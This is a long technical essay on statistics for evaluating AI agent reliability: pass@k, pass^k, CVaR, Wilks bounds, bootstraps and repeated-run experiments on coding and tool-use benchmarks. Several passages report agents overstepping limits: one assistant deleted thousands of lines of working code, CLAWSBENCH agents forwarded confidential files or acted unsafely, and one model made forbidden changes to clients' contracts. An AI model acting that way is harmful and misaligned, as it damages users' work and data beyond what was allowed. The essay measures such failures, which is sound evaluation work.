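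Customer service is different because a customer whose refund goes wrong can't pick a better conversation from a set of ten. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work. Its agents handle requests for a simulated shop or airline, and a language model plays the customer. A run passes if the database ends up in the correct state and the agent has told the customer everything they needed to know.

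If a task passes c times in n runs, the unbiased estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

pass^k = choose(c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Suppose an agent passes 8 runs out of 10. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 56 of them contain only passes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 56/252 = 0.22.

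Raising the observed pass rate to the fifth power instead (0.8⁵ = 0.33) gives an estimate that is too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut amounts to drawing runs with replacement, so the same pass can count several times. Suppose a task has a 50% success rate and a tester runs it twice. The true pass^2 is 0.25. The shortcut gives 1 if both runs pass, 0.25 if one does and 0 if neither does, which averages 0.375. The unbiased formula gives 1 if both pass and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k is too low on average.

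Testers also have to estimate pass^k and pass@k for each task separately before averaging. Applying the formulas to the overall success rate gives a different answer if some tasks are harder than others. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that differences in difficulty can only raise pass^k and lower pass@k, compared with the values calculated from the overall rate.

An average success rate can be a poor guide to the results of repeated runs, because success rates vary between tasks. GPT-4o passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run and about 25% on all of eight runs. If every task had had a 61% success rate, the second figure would have been 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and weak on others. Codex solved 28.8% of its test problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. If each problem had had a 28.8% chance of being solved, 100 attempts would have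 solved practically all of them. One problem shown by Chen and colleagues had a success rate of only 0.5%, so 100 attempts would solve it 39% of the time.

### Two benchmarks with the same mean

Suppose an agent takes two benchmarks of 100 tasks each. On the even benchmark, it has an 80% chance of passing each task. On the split benchmark, it always passes 80 tasks and always fails the other 20.

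One more summary is useful here: the average of the lowest 5% of task success rates, which is CVaR over tasks instead of runs.

| Measure | Even benchmark | Split benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CVaR over all runs | 0 | 0 |
| pass@5 | 0.9997 | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| CVaR over task success rates | 0.8 | 0 |

Pass^5 favours the split benchmark and CVaR over task success rates favours the even one, although both sound like measures of reliability.

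Average pass^5 is higher on the split benchmark than on the even one because p⁵ rises slowly at first and steeply near 1. A task that improves from 80% to 100% adds 0.67 to its pass^5, while a task that drops from 80% to zero loses only 0.33, and the split benchmark has four improved tasks for every one that drops. CVaR over task success rates depends only on the five weakest tasks, so gains on other tasks can't offset losses there.

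The better result depends on what a user can do about failures. A company that can identify the 20 impossible tasks and give them to its staff would prefer the split pattern, because the agent never fails on the rest. A company that can detect failures and afford to retry would prefer the even pattern, because five attempts at a task almost always produce a success. For a company that can do neither, one request in five fails under either pattern.

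CVaR over task success rates is harder to estimate than pass^5. With five runs per task, about 6% of the even benchmark's tasks would pass at most twice by chance alone. The estimated CVaR would then be around 0.37, less than half the true value, while the same five runs give an unbiased estimate of pass^5. One run per task isn't enough to estimate either measure or to distinguish the two benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran 500 coding tasks ten times each, complain that many studies of agents run each task only once.

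The lowest success rates can also reflect mistakes in the benchmark. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is usually broken. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked those with low success rates. When they later read 40 failed GPT-4o runs, they still traced four to typos or ambiguities in the instructions. A tester who reports CVaR over tasks should therefore read the tasks with the lowest success rates first.

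Repeated runs can also show what kind of improvement a change has made. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27B, an open-weight model, before and after further training on business tasks. Its mean success rate rose in all five scenarios and its pass^k also rose, but its pass@20 barely changed. The training had mostly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve. In the banking scenario, the mean rose from 0.48 to 0.62, yet the observed success rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those drops may be due to chance, but the mean would hide real ones too.

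### A chemistry agent and its pass threshold

In *El Agente Gráfico*, Bai, Aldossary and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on university-level quantum chemistry. Each of eight language models attempted 12 tasks (six exercises at two levels of difficulty) ten times. A program checked the numerical results, and GPT-4o graded the whole record of each run against a rubric. Both gave scores from 0 to 1, which the researchers turned into passes and failures in three ways.

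| Model | Required to pass | 1 run | pass^3 | pass^5 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Both scores at least 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | Numerical score of 1 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4.1 | Numerical score of 1, rubric at least 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5 | Both scores at least 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | Numerical score of 1 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
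| GPT-5 | Numerical score of 1, rubric at least 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Pass^k magnifies the effect of a stricter threshold. Between the loosest and the strictest requirement, GPT-4.1's success rate on one run falls by about a fifth, but its pass^10 falls by about nine tenths. The threshold also affects how models compare, since GPT-5 beats GPT-5.2 by 0.94 to 0.84 under the loosest requirement but ties with it at 0.82 when only a perfect numerical score counts. CVaR over runs would not distinguish the models here, because every model fails more than 5% of its runs under every requirement and so has a CVaR of 0.

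GPT-4.1's pass^10 of 0.11 is close to 0.81¹⁰, which is 0.12. The match seems to come from the method of calculation, so it probably doesn't show that the failures were spread evenly over the tasks. With ten runs per task, a task's pass^10 can only be 1 or 0, so the average over 12 tasks must be a multiple of 1/12, such as 0.08 or 0.17, and cannot be 0.11. Treating all 120 runs, 97 of which passed, as attempts at a single task gives 0.11 and also reproduces the published pass^3 and pass^5.

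The average over tasks could be anything from 0 to 0.75, depending on how the 97 passes were distributed. Bai and colleagues mention that GPT-4.1 often built the wrong type of molecule in one of the harder exercises, so at least some of its failures were concentrated in that exercise, and the true figure may well be higher than 0.11.

Small changes to a pass threshold don't always affect the ranking of models much. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, counts a task towards pass^3 only if the lowest of its three scores reaches 0.75. Its developers recalculated the ranking at other thresholds and used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, to compare the results with the original. The correlation was at least 0.89 for thresholds between 0.70 and 0.80, but only 0.74 for a threshold of 0.90, which means that roughly one pair of models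 in eight had changed places.

### Scoring severity

Separating tasks shows where an agent fails, but not how severe the failures are. Testers can include severity by giving worse failures lower scores.

Failures vary widely in severity. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) used a five-point scale, from cosmetic to critical, to grade incidents that users of coding assistants had reported on GitHub. In one incident, an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours and added 555 lines that didn't work. In another, an agent set up an expensive database for a tiny dataset and wasted $2,400 over six months. That agent's code passed its syntax checks, so a pass/fail test could have missed the problem. Reports like these can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody reports the runs that went well.

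*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the errors of open-weight language models on a nine-point scale and projected how many catastrophic errors each model would make in a million queries. The projected counts differed by a factor of about ten between models with the same accuracy. Larger models made fewer minor errors, but a higher proportion of their errors were catastrophic fabrications. The projection assumes that errors are independent, so the factor of ten is a rough estimate.

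To calculate CVaR, a tester has to turn grades into numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine the result. Two published benchmarks use very different scales. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. *HALF* (2025), a fairness benchmark, weights areas of use at 1, 2 and 3, depending on whether the consequences there are mild, moderate or severe.

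Suppose two agents handle refunds, and both fail 20% of their runs. All of agent G's failures are moderate, such as paying the wrong amount. Agent H makes a formatting error in 18% of runs and deletes the database in 2%. With pass/fail scores, both have a mean of 0.8 and a CVaR of 0. If a successful run scores 0 and a failed run scores minus its weight, the results are:

| Weights for mild, moderate, severe | G's mean | H's mean | G's CVaR | H's CVaR |
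|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.40 | −0.24 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| 1, 8, 24 | −1.60 | −0.66 | −8.0 | −10.2 |

H has the better mean on both scales. Its CVaR is better on the first scale but worse on the second, where two deletions in every 100 runs outweigh everything else in the tail. CVaR now contains information that the mean lacks, but only because more than 5% of runs fail. If fewer than 5% of an agent's runs failed, all the failures would be in the tail, and CVaR would again be 20 times the mean.

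No severity scale is neutral. *First, do NOHARM* searched for weights that kept the ranking of models stable, which is useful for a leaderboard but isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. The right weight can also depend on who is using the system. *HALF* would move a translation tool into its severe category if a hospital used the tool for patient instructions. The number of grades matters too. When *ERRORQUAKE* merged its nine grades into seven, the rank correlation it used as a check fell to 0.43, and with five grades to 0.16.

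## How many runs a tail estimate needs

A tester who makes only a few runs may not see the lower tail at all. Each run has a 5% chance of landing in the worst 5% of the score distribution, so the chance that n independent runs include at least one from the worst 5% is

1 − 0.95^n

The chance that at least one independent run scores in the worst 5% is 23% for 5 runs, 40% for 10, 64% for 20 and 95% for 59. A tester who does only five runs will probably see no scores from that tail.

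### The lowest of 59 runs

The same calculation shows that the lowest of 59 scores is a 95% lower confidence bound on the 5th percentile. If q is the true 5th percentile, at least 5% of runs score q or less. The chance that a single run scores above q is then at most 0.95, and the chance that 59 runs all do is at most 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The lowest of the 59 scores is therefore at or below q at least 95% of the time. If that score is 62, a tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the agent's runs score 62 or more. With 58 runs, the confidence falls just short of 95%.

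A tester with more runs can use the second-lowest score instead. It lies above q only if at most one run scores q or less, and the chance of that is at most

0.95^n + n × 0.05 × 0.95^(n−1)

The probability that at most one run scores below the true 5th percentile first drops below 5% at 93 runs. For pass/fail scores, 59 passes in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Testers often approximate this limit with the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of runs.

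*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Mendizábal Sanz, 2024) traces the method to the American statistician Samuel Wilks, who published it in 1941 in answer to a problem posed by Walter Shewhart, a founder of industrial quality control. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, began using it at the end of the 1980s, and it is now the dominant method in nuclear accident analysis. For example, engineers must show that in a loss-of-coolant accident, when a reactor loses the water that cools its fuel, the metal cladding around the fuel stays below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95% (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*). They can simulate the accident 59 times with randomly drawn inputs and check that the highest temperature is below the limit. Here the worst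 outcomes are the highest values rather than the lowest, but the mathematics is the same.

The bound works for any shape of distribution, and it is deliberately pessimistic. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, calculated how far it typically overshoots when the results follow a bell curve. Turned round for the lower tail, their figures are:

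| Runs | Score used as the bound | Percentile on which it typically falls |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | Lowest | 1.0 |
| 93 | Second lowest | 1.7 |
| 124 | Third lowest | 2.1 |
| 153 | Fourth lowest | 2.3 |
| 181 | Fifth lowest | 2.5 |

Hallee and Metzroth recommended 153 runs for safety calculations at Idaho National Laboratory, as a compromise between fewer runs and greater accuracy. Hessling (2016), in *Sampling Variance and Bias of the Wilks Conservative Estimate of Confidence Intervals*, warned that the approach only appears ideal. Mendizábal Sanz accepts that the bound varies more from sample to sample than other estimates do, but thinks a regulator may welcome this because it tends to push results closer to the safety limit. Someone comparing two language models has less reason to welcome it, because a valid bound can be a terrible estimate. Agent B's 5th percentile is 75, but it scores 0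 in 4% of its runs, so the lowest of 59 runs will be 0 about 91% of the time.

The tester must also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose an agent has to score at least 60 in 95% of its runs. The tester plans 59 runs, but if exactly one falls short, adds 34 more and applies the 93-run rule, which allows one bad run. Under this policy, an agent that falls short in 5% of its runs has a 7.5% chance of being accepted, instead of 5%.

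### What software returns for small samples

Software will calculate a 5th percentile from any number of runs, however few. NumPy's documentation lists nine methods. The default, linear interpolation, sorts the n scores from lowest to highest and looks up the position

0.05 × (n − 1) + 1

With five runs, NumPy's default method places the 5th percentile at position 1.2 in the sorted scores, so it returns the lowest score plus a fifth of the gap to the next. For scores of 30, 60, 70, 75 and 80, that is 36. Another of the nine methods, "inverted_cdf", follows the definition used for agents A to D and gives 30. This method returns the lowest score for any sample of up to 20 runs.

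The CVaR estimate is also 30, because the 5% tail of 20 or fewer runs contains at most one run. On benchmarks that publish five runs per system, CVaR therefore equals the worst run's score.

Both estimates are usually too high when the sample is small. Take an agent whose scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, so that its true 5th percentile is 5 and its true CVaR is 2.5. These are the averages a tester would get over many repeated tests:

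| Runs in each test | Average 5th percentile (NumPy default) | Average CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| 10 | 13.2 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| 30 | 7.9 | 4.3 |
| 59 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| True value | 5.0 | 2.5 |

The sample CVaR is generally too high on average, and never too low, because the maximisation formula picks the trial cutoff that gives the highest value on the sample. That value is at least as high as the one from using the true 5th percentile as the cutoff, which would give the right answer on average.

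The bias is much worse for an agent with rare, severe failures. Agent B's true CVaR is 15. The average estimate would be 61 with five runs, because 82% of five-run tests contain no zero and give an estimate of 75. It would be 33 with 20 runs and still 21 with 100. A tester should therefore not compare the CVaR of a system with five runs to that of a system with 100, because the smaller sample inflates the estimate more.

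### The standard error of CVaR

*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011), which credits the underlying result to Chen (2008), shows that when each test has many runs, CVaR estimates from repeated tests approximately follow a bell curve. The formula for the estimate's variance uses each run's shortfall S, the number of points by which the run falls below the true 5th percentile q, or zero if it doesn't.

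Let V be the variance of the scores within the tail. The mean of S is α(q − CVaR), and the mean of S² is α[V + (q − CVaR)²]. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives the variance of S:

α[V + (1 − α)(q − CVaR)²]

The CVaR estimate behaves like q minus the average shortfall divided by α, so its variance is the variance of S divided by α²n:

Variance of the CVaR estimate ≈ [V + (1 − α)(q − CVaR)²] / (αn)

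The standard error is the square root of this variance. The first term in the brackets reflects the spread of the tail scores, and the second reflects chance variation in how many runs land in the tail. The divisor, αn, is the expected number of runs in the tail, which is only 5 when a tester makes 100 runs.

Agent B's tail is four parts 0 to one part 75, so V is 900. Its percentile is 60 points above its CVaR. With 100 runs the variance is

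(900 + 0.95 × 60²) / 5 = 864

and the standard error is 29 points, against 1.5 points for B's mean. To reduce it to 10 points, a tester would need 864 runs, and for 5 points about 3,500. B is an extreme case. For bell-shaped scores, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many runs, whereas for B it takes 400 times as many.

The 29 points are only a rough guide, because a sample of 100 runs is not large when about five of them matter. B's CVaR estimate can take only six values:

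| Zeros in 100 runs | CVaR estimate | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 2% |
| 1 | 60 | 7% |
| 2 | 45 | 14% |
| 3 | 30 | 20% |
| 4 | 15 | 20% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 37% |

The standard deviation of these estimates is 21 points, not 29, and their distribution is far from normal. With a standard error of 29, the usual 95% interval of two standard errors either side of the true value would run from −43 to 73, even though the scale starts at 0.

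Ties at the percentile can make the formula fail. For agent D, which scores 15 in exactly 5% of its runs, V is 0 and the percentile equals the CVaR, so the formula gives a standard error of 0. The true standard deviation of the CVaR estimate over tests of 100 runs is 14 points, because many tests contain fewer than five of D's bad runs. The formula holds only if the distribution has no gap at the percentile, and D's has a gap of 60 points.

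The tester doesn't know V, q or CVaR and has to estimate them from the same runs. If a 100-run test of agent B contains either no zeros or at least five, every run in the sample's tail has the same value and the estimated standard error is 0. This happens in 39% of such tests, so a tester should be suspicious of a tail estimate with a standard error of 0.

### The bootstrap and failures nobody has seen

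The bootstrap is a popular way to get a confidence interval without a formula. A computer draws a new sample of n runs from the n observed ones, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the measure, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling only repeats scores that the tester has already observed. If 20 runs of agent B contain no zero, which happens 44% of the time, every resample has a CVaR of 75 and the interval goes from 75 to 75. More resampling doesn't help, because it adds no information beyond the original 20 runs.

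*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals like this for agents tested on 44 tasks in simulated email, calendar, document and messaging services. On 24 of the tasks, an agent could do harm, for instance by forwarding confidential files. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each of these 24 tasks five times without added guidance on using the services and took no unsafe action, so the bootstrap interval for its rate of unsafe actions was 0% to 0%. Even if the roughly 120 runs had been independent, a true rate of up to 2.5% would have been compatible with this result. Li and colleagues attribute such results to agents mostly failing to find their tools. With guidance, the same model acted unsafely in 23% of runs.

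The bootstrap is more useful when more runs fall in the tail. Out of 100 runs of agent C, about ten score 45, and nearly every resample will contain at least five of them.

### Guarantees for scores with fixed limits

If scores can't go below a known minimum, a tester can allow for unseen failures by assuming they all score the minimum. Brown (2007) proved in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* that, for bounded quantities, the chance of a large error in the usual CVaR estimate shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. In *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019) gave bounds that were significantly tighter in most of their experiments.

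Thomas and Learned-Miller's approach relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a sample can mislead about a whole distribution. With 95% confidence, the true share of runs at or below any score exceeds the observed share by no more than

ε = √(ln 20 / (2n))

To get a lower bound on CVaR, the tester changes the scores of the best-scoring share ε of the runs to the lowest possible score, then calculates the CVaR of the result. For 100 runs, ε is 12 percentage points. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes this bound as the CVaR of a more pessimistic distribution. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) calls Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds the state of the art.

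The guarantee is expensive. Until ε falls below 5%, the reassigned runs fill the whole tail and the bound is just the bottom of the scale, whatever the agent scored. That takes 600 runs. Agent A never scores below 70, but after 1,000 runs ε is still 3.9%, and the guaranteed CVaR is

(3.87 × 0 + 1.13 × 70) / 5 = 15.8

After 10,000 runs it would be 53.

In errata to the 2019 paper, Thomas (2020) notes that the newer interval widens in proportion to 1/α, where α is the tail level, and Brown's in proportion to 1/√α. At the 5% level, those factors are 20 and 4.5. But Brown's bound requires a continuous distribution, so it doesn't apply to most graded test scores, which have ties. The errata also correct a claim about the newer bound, which depends on the worst possible loss but not on the best possible result. A tester therefore needs to know only the lowest possible score.

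A tester who decides in advance to count how often agent A scores below 70 can get a much tighter bound. If none of 1,000 runs does, the true share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Even if that 0.3% of runs all scored 0, A's CVaR would be at least 65.8. The general bound is much weaker because it allows the same error of 3.9 percentage points everywhere in the distribution, although a sample estimates the extreme ends more precisely than the middle. Berk–Jones bounds account for this and are narrower at the ends.

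### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied bounds of this kind to language models in *Prompt Risk Control*, a method for choosing the instructions that a company adds to every user's query. The company supplies several candidate prompts, a set of representative queries, and a loss for each response, such as a toxicity score. It also picks a risk measure, which may be the mean, value at risk, CVaR or a measure of inequality such as the Gini coefficient. For each prompt, the method calculates an upper bound on the risk, using either Kolmogorov–Smirnov bounds (which have the same width everywhere) or Berk–Jones bounds. It keeps the prompts whose upper bounds are below the company's limit.

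In one illustration, a company combines five instructions with five example conversations to make 25 prompts. It wants to be 95% sure that the 80th percentile of toxicity is no higher than 0.125. It can then choose the qualifying prompt with the most helpful answers.

The illustration uses a 20% tail, and a CVaR example in the same paper uses the worst 15%. Tails this wide need far fewer samples. For a single prompt, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound becomes informative at 38 samples for a 20% tail and at 600 for a 5% tail.

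The guarantee holds only if the test queries are drawn independently from the queries the system will face in use. *Prompt Risk Control* extends some of the bounds to cases where the mix of queries changes, but this requires at least unlabelled examples of the new queries. The guarantee also stops holding if a provider changes the model without telling its customers. The tail in the paper consists of the queries with the worst responses, so a good result doesn't show that the same query would get a good answer every time.

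### Scores with no lower limit

CVaR is harder to estimate for an agent that can lose unlimited money. Suppose the agent loses $10 million in one run out of 100,000. That loss alone lowers its CVaR by $2,000, but a tester who makes 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of never seeing it. The 5th percentile doesn't have this problem. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) derives bounds for value at risk with no restriction on the tail, but its bounds for CVaR require extreme losses to be suitably rare. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) relaxes this requirement to cover some heavy-tailed distributions, in which extreme losses are more common, by using an estimator that cuts off the largest observations.

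Extreme value theory makes a stronger assumption and gets more out of the data. Its central result is that, for a wide class of distributions, losses beyond a high threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distributions. In the peaks-over-threshold method, an analyst picks a threshold u and fits two numbers to the losses beyond it: a scale σ and a shape ξ. A larger ξ means a heavier tail. If a share p of runs lose more than u, then

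value at risk = u + (σ/ξ) × [(p/α)^ξ − 1]

CVaR = (value at risk + σ − ξu) / (1 − ξ)

Suppose an agent runs a simulated shop and loses more than $100 in 10% of its runs, and the fitted scale is $50. The shape then has a large effect on CVaR:

| Shape ξ | Value at risk | CVaR, as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limit as ξ shrinks) | $135 | $185 |
| 0.3 | $139 | $226 |
| 0.6 | $143 | $332 |

With 200 runs, an analyst would have to estimate ξ from about 20 losses, and all three rows could easily remain plausible. Value at risk hardly changes across those rows, but CVaR nearly doubles.

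*Asymptotic Normality of the Conditional Value-at-Risk based Pickands Estimator* (2024) explains how ξ limits estimation. CVaR exists only if ξ is below 1, because otherwise the average loss is infinite. The usual bell-curve standard error requires ξ to be below ½, so it isn't valid in the last row of the table. A threshold too close to the middle of the distribution biases the estimate because the Pareto curve fits badly there, while one too far out leaves few losses to work with. *Nonparametric estimation of conditional value-at-risk and expected shortfall* (2016) and *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) both propose corrections for the bias.

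For language models, the main doubt is whether moderately bad runs can be used to predict how bad the worst ones are. The method is plausible for a shop agent that loses money by ordering slightly too much stock in most bad runs and far too much in a few. It would fail for agent B, whose scores drop from 75 to 0 with nothing in between. We also learn little from twenty slow or clumsy runs about the chance that an agent deletes a database. Importance sampling addresses that problem more directly by producing more of the rare failures.

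### Five repeats or thirty

Li and colleagues' *CLAWSBENCH* includes one of the few direct checks of how many repeats an agent benchmark needs. They first ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 30 times on each of 40 tasks, then chose five repeats per task for the main experiment, which covered 33 combinations of model, software and instructions.

To justify the choice, they randomly drew ten of each task's 30 runs, split them into two halves of five, and measured the correlation across tasks between the two halves' results. They then used the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard adjustment, to convert this correlation into the reliability of all ten runs together. They repeated the procedure 1,000 times and did the same with 20 and 30 runs.

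| Measure | Reliability, 10 runs | 20 runs | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success rate | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Unsafe action rate | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Safe completion rate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These figures are slightly too high for five runs, because they apply to ten or more. Reversing the adjustment gives reliabilities of about 0.87, 0.73 and 0.81 for five runs. The unsafe action rate, which is the closest of the three to a tail measure, is the least reliable.

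Li and colleagues also compared the 30-run averages with the five-run averages from the main experiment under the same conditions. The correlation across tasks was 0.92, but the two averages differed by more than 0.3 on six of the 40 tasks, on scales of 0 to 1 or −1 to 1. They concluded that five repeats were enough to compare whole conditions, but warned that results for individual tasks remain noisy.

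High correlations are easy to get when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In the best-performing condition, the agent passed 22 of the 44 tasks at least 60% of the time and never passed another 16, so even a few runs would put most tasks in roughly the right order. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that five runs are enough to find a rare failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, made forbidden changes to clients' contracts in 3 of its 20 attempts at one task. If its true rate was 15%, the chance of seeing no such changes would be 44% in five runs and less than 1% in 30. If the rate was 5%, the chance would be 77% in five runs and 21% in 30.

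### Pooling runs across tasks

A benchmark with 44 tasks and five runs of each has 220 scores. Pooling them for a tail estimate has two drawbacks, even though 220 seems like enough.

One is that runs of the same task tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent runs. In *CLAWSBENCH*'s preliminary experiment, the correlation ρ between runs of the same task was 0.48. For estimating a mean, k runs on each of N tasks are worth

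Nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Forty tasks with five runs each are worth about 68 independent runs, and with 30 runs each, about 80. Making six times as many runs adds very little, which is why five repeats can be a sensible choice for a benchmark average even though they are useless for the tail of a single task.

A confidence interval has to account for this correlation. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed compared several bootstrap methods on simulated data with a known accuracy of 70%. The cluster bootstrap, which Li and colleagues also used, performed best. It resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together. With 200 tasks and five runs of each, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. Also resampling the runs within each task made the intervals about 30% wider than necessary. These simulations concerned average accuracy, so they don't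 show that the cluster bootstrap works equally well for CVaR.

Pooling also changes what the tail means. The pooled tail contains the worst results across different tasks, and many of those results may come from tasks that are simply hard. One *CLAWSBENCH* task asked agents to share documents from a folder that also held confidential contracts. With instructions on how to use the services, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Google's Gemini CLI got the lowest possible score, −1, in all ten of its runs, five in each of two conditions. The worst 5% of 220 runs is 11 runs, so in each condition this one task would make up nearly half of the pooled tail. Users would face those failures only if they shared folders, but then they would face them every time.

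Pooled CVaR is the right measure for a company whose requests arrive in the same proportions as the benchmark's tasks. *Prompt Risk Control* makes a similar assumption about queries. If the proportions differ, the tester can weight the tasks to match, but the estimate for a rare and dangerous type of request may then depend on only a few runs.

Some testers may prefer to subtract each task's average from its scores and pool the differences, so that hard tasks no longer dominate the tail. This isolates the variation between runs but assumes that the variation has a similar shape on every task. That is doubtful on a fixed scale, since a task with an average of 20 out of 100 can't produce a run 60 points below average. With few runs per task, this method also understates failures, because a bad run lowers the average it is compared with. Suppose an agent scores 80 in 95% of runs and 10 in the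 rest, for a true average of 76.5. If one of five runs scores 10, the observed average is 66, and the bad run appears to be 56 points below average instead of 66.5.

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between covering many tasks and learning about the tail of each. With 1,200 runs, they could run 240 tasks five times each and get a good estimate of average performance. They could instead run 20 tasks 60 times each, which is enough for a Wilks bound on each task. Each bound would have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about one of the 20 might be wrong.

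## Experiments that repeat pass/fail benchmarks

Researchers who repeat whole benchmarks have mostly run many tasks a few times each. Four large experiments published in 2026 used three to ten runs per task. That is too few to describe the lower tail of results on any one task, but enough to measure how often an agent passes a task on one run and fails it on the next.

### Ten attempts at a coding benchmark

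Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested three open-weight models on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-32B is a general-purpose model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further on coding, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model worked in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and feed the results back to it. The researchers wrote a minimal scaffold called nano-agent and also used R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE-preview's developers used during training. They tested each model and scaffold pair at the temperature the model's developers recommend and again at 0. Each of the 12 configurations attempted every task ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

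SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of capability, so the pass rates matter less than the spread between repeats. The best and worst whole-benchmark scores for the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

The widest gap occurred at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored from 60.6% to 66.6%. The standard deviation was higher at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting in four of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and no lower in the other two. A standard deviation estimated from ten scores is accurate only to within about a quarter of its value, so some of those increases may be due to chance. But there is no sign that temperature 0 made the scores steadier, and it cut DeepSWE-preview's mean score in R2E-Gym from 34.4% to 19.2%.

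Repeated runs diverge early. With DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0. In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same repair to Django, a Python web framework, twice at temperature 0. The runs were identical for 93 tokens, after which one began looking for a particular class and the other began checking the source code more generally. The first searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

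With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two whole-benchmark scores from the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A published improvement of 2 or 3 points, based on one attempt per task, may therefore be luck. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2 points, a tester needs nine repeats of the benchmark for each agent, and 36 repeats for an improvement of 1 point. Those figures are for comparing averages, whereas a 95% confidence bound on the 5th percentile of the whole-benchmark score would take 59 repeats.

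### What an average over 500 tasks hides

The same data give a very different impression of reliability when the results for each task are kept apart. These are the figures for two of the configurations at their recommended temperatures:

| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean whole-benchmark score | 34.4% | 63.5% |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 points | 1.1 points |
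| Lowest and highest of ten | 31.6% and 37.0% | 61.8% and 65.0% |
| 5th percentile, if scores follow a bell curve | 31.9% | 61.7% |
| Tasks on which all of five runs pass (pass^5) | 15.5% | 49.1% |
| Tasks on which some of five runs pass | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| Tasks on which none of five runs passes | 47.1% | 23.8% |

DeepSWE-preview could be expected to score about 32% or more in 19 out of 20 repeats of the benchmark. Its results on individual tasks are less steady. With five attempts at each task, it would pass all five on only 15.5% of tasks and have a mixture of passes and failures on more than a third.

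The bell curve is a reasonable assumption here because a whole-benchmark score is an average of 500 results, although it was a poor assumption for agent B. Eleven of the 12 configurations passed a standard test of whether scores follow a bell curve, but Bjarnason and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weak with ten scores. Without the assumption, ten scores would be too few for a useful estimate, because the worst 5% of them amounts to only half a score.

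If task i has success rate pᵢ and the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the whole-benchmark score is

√(average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / 500)

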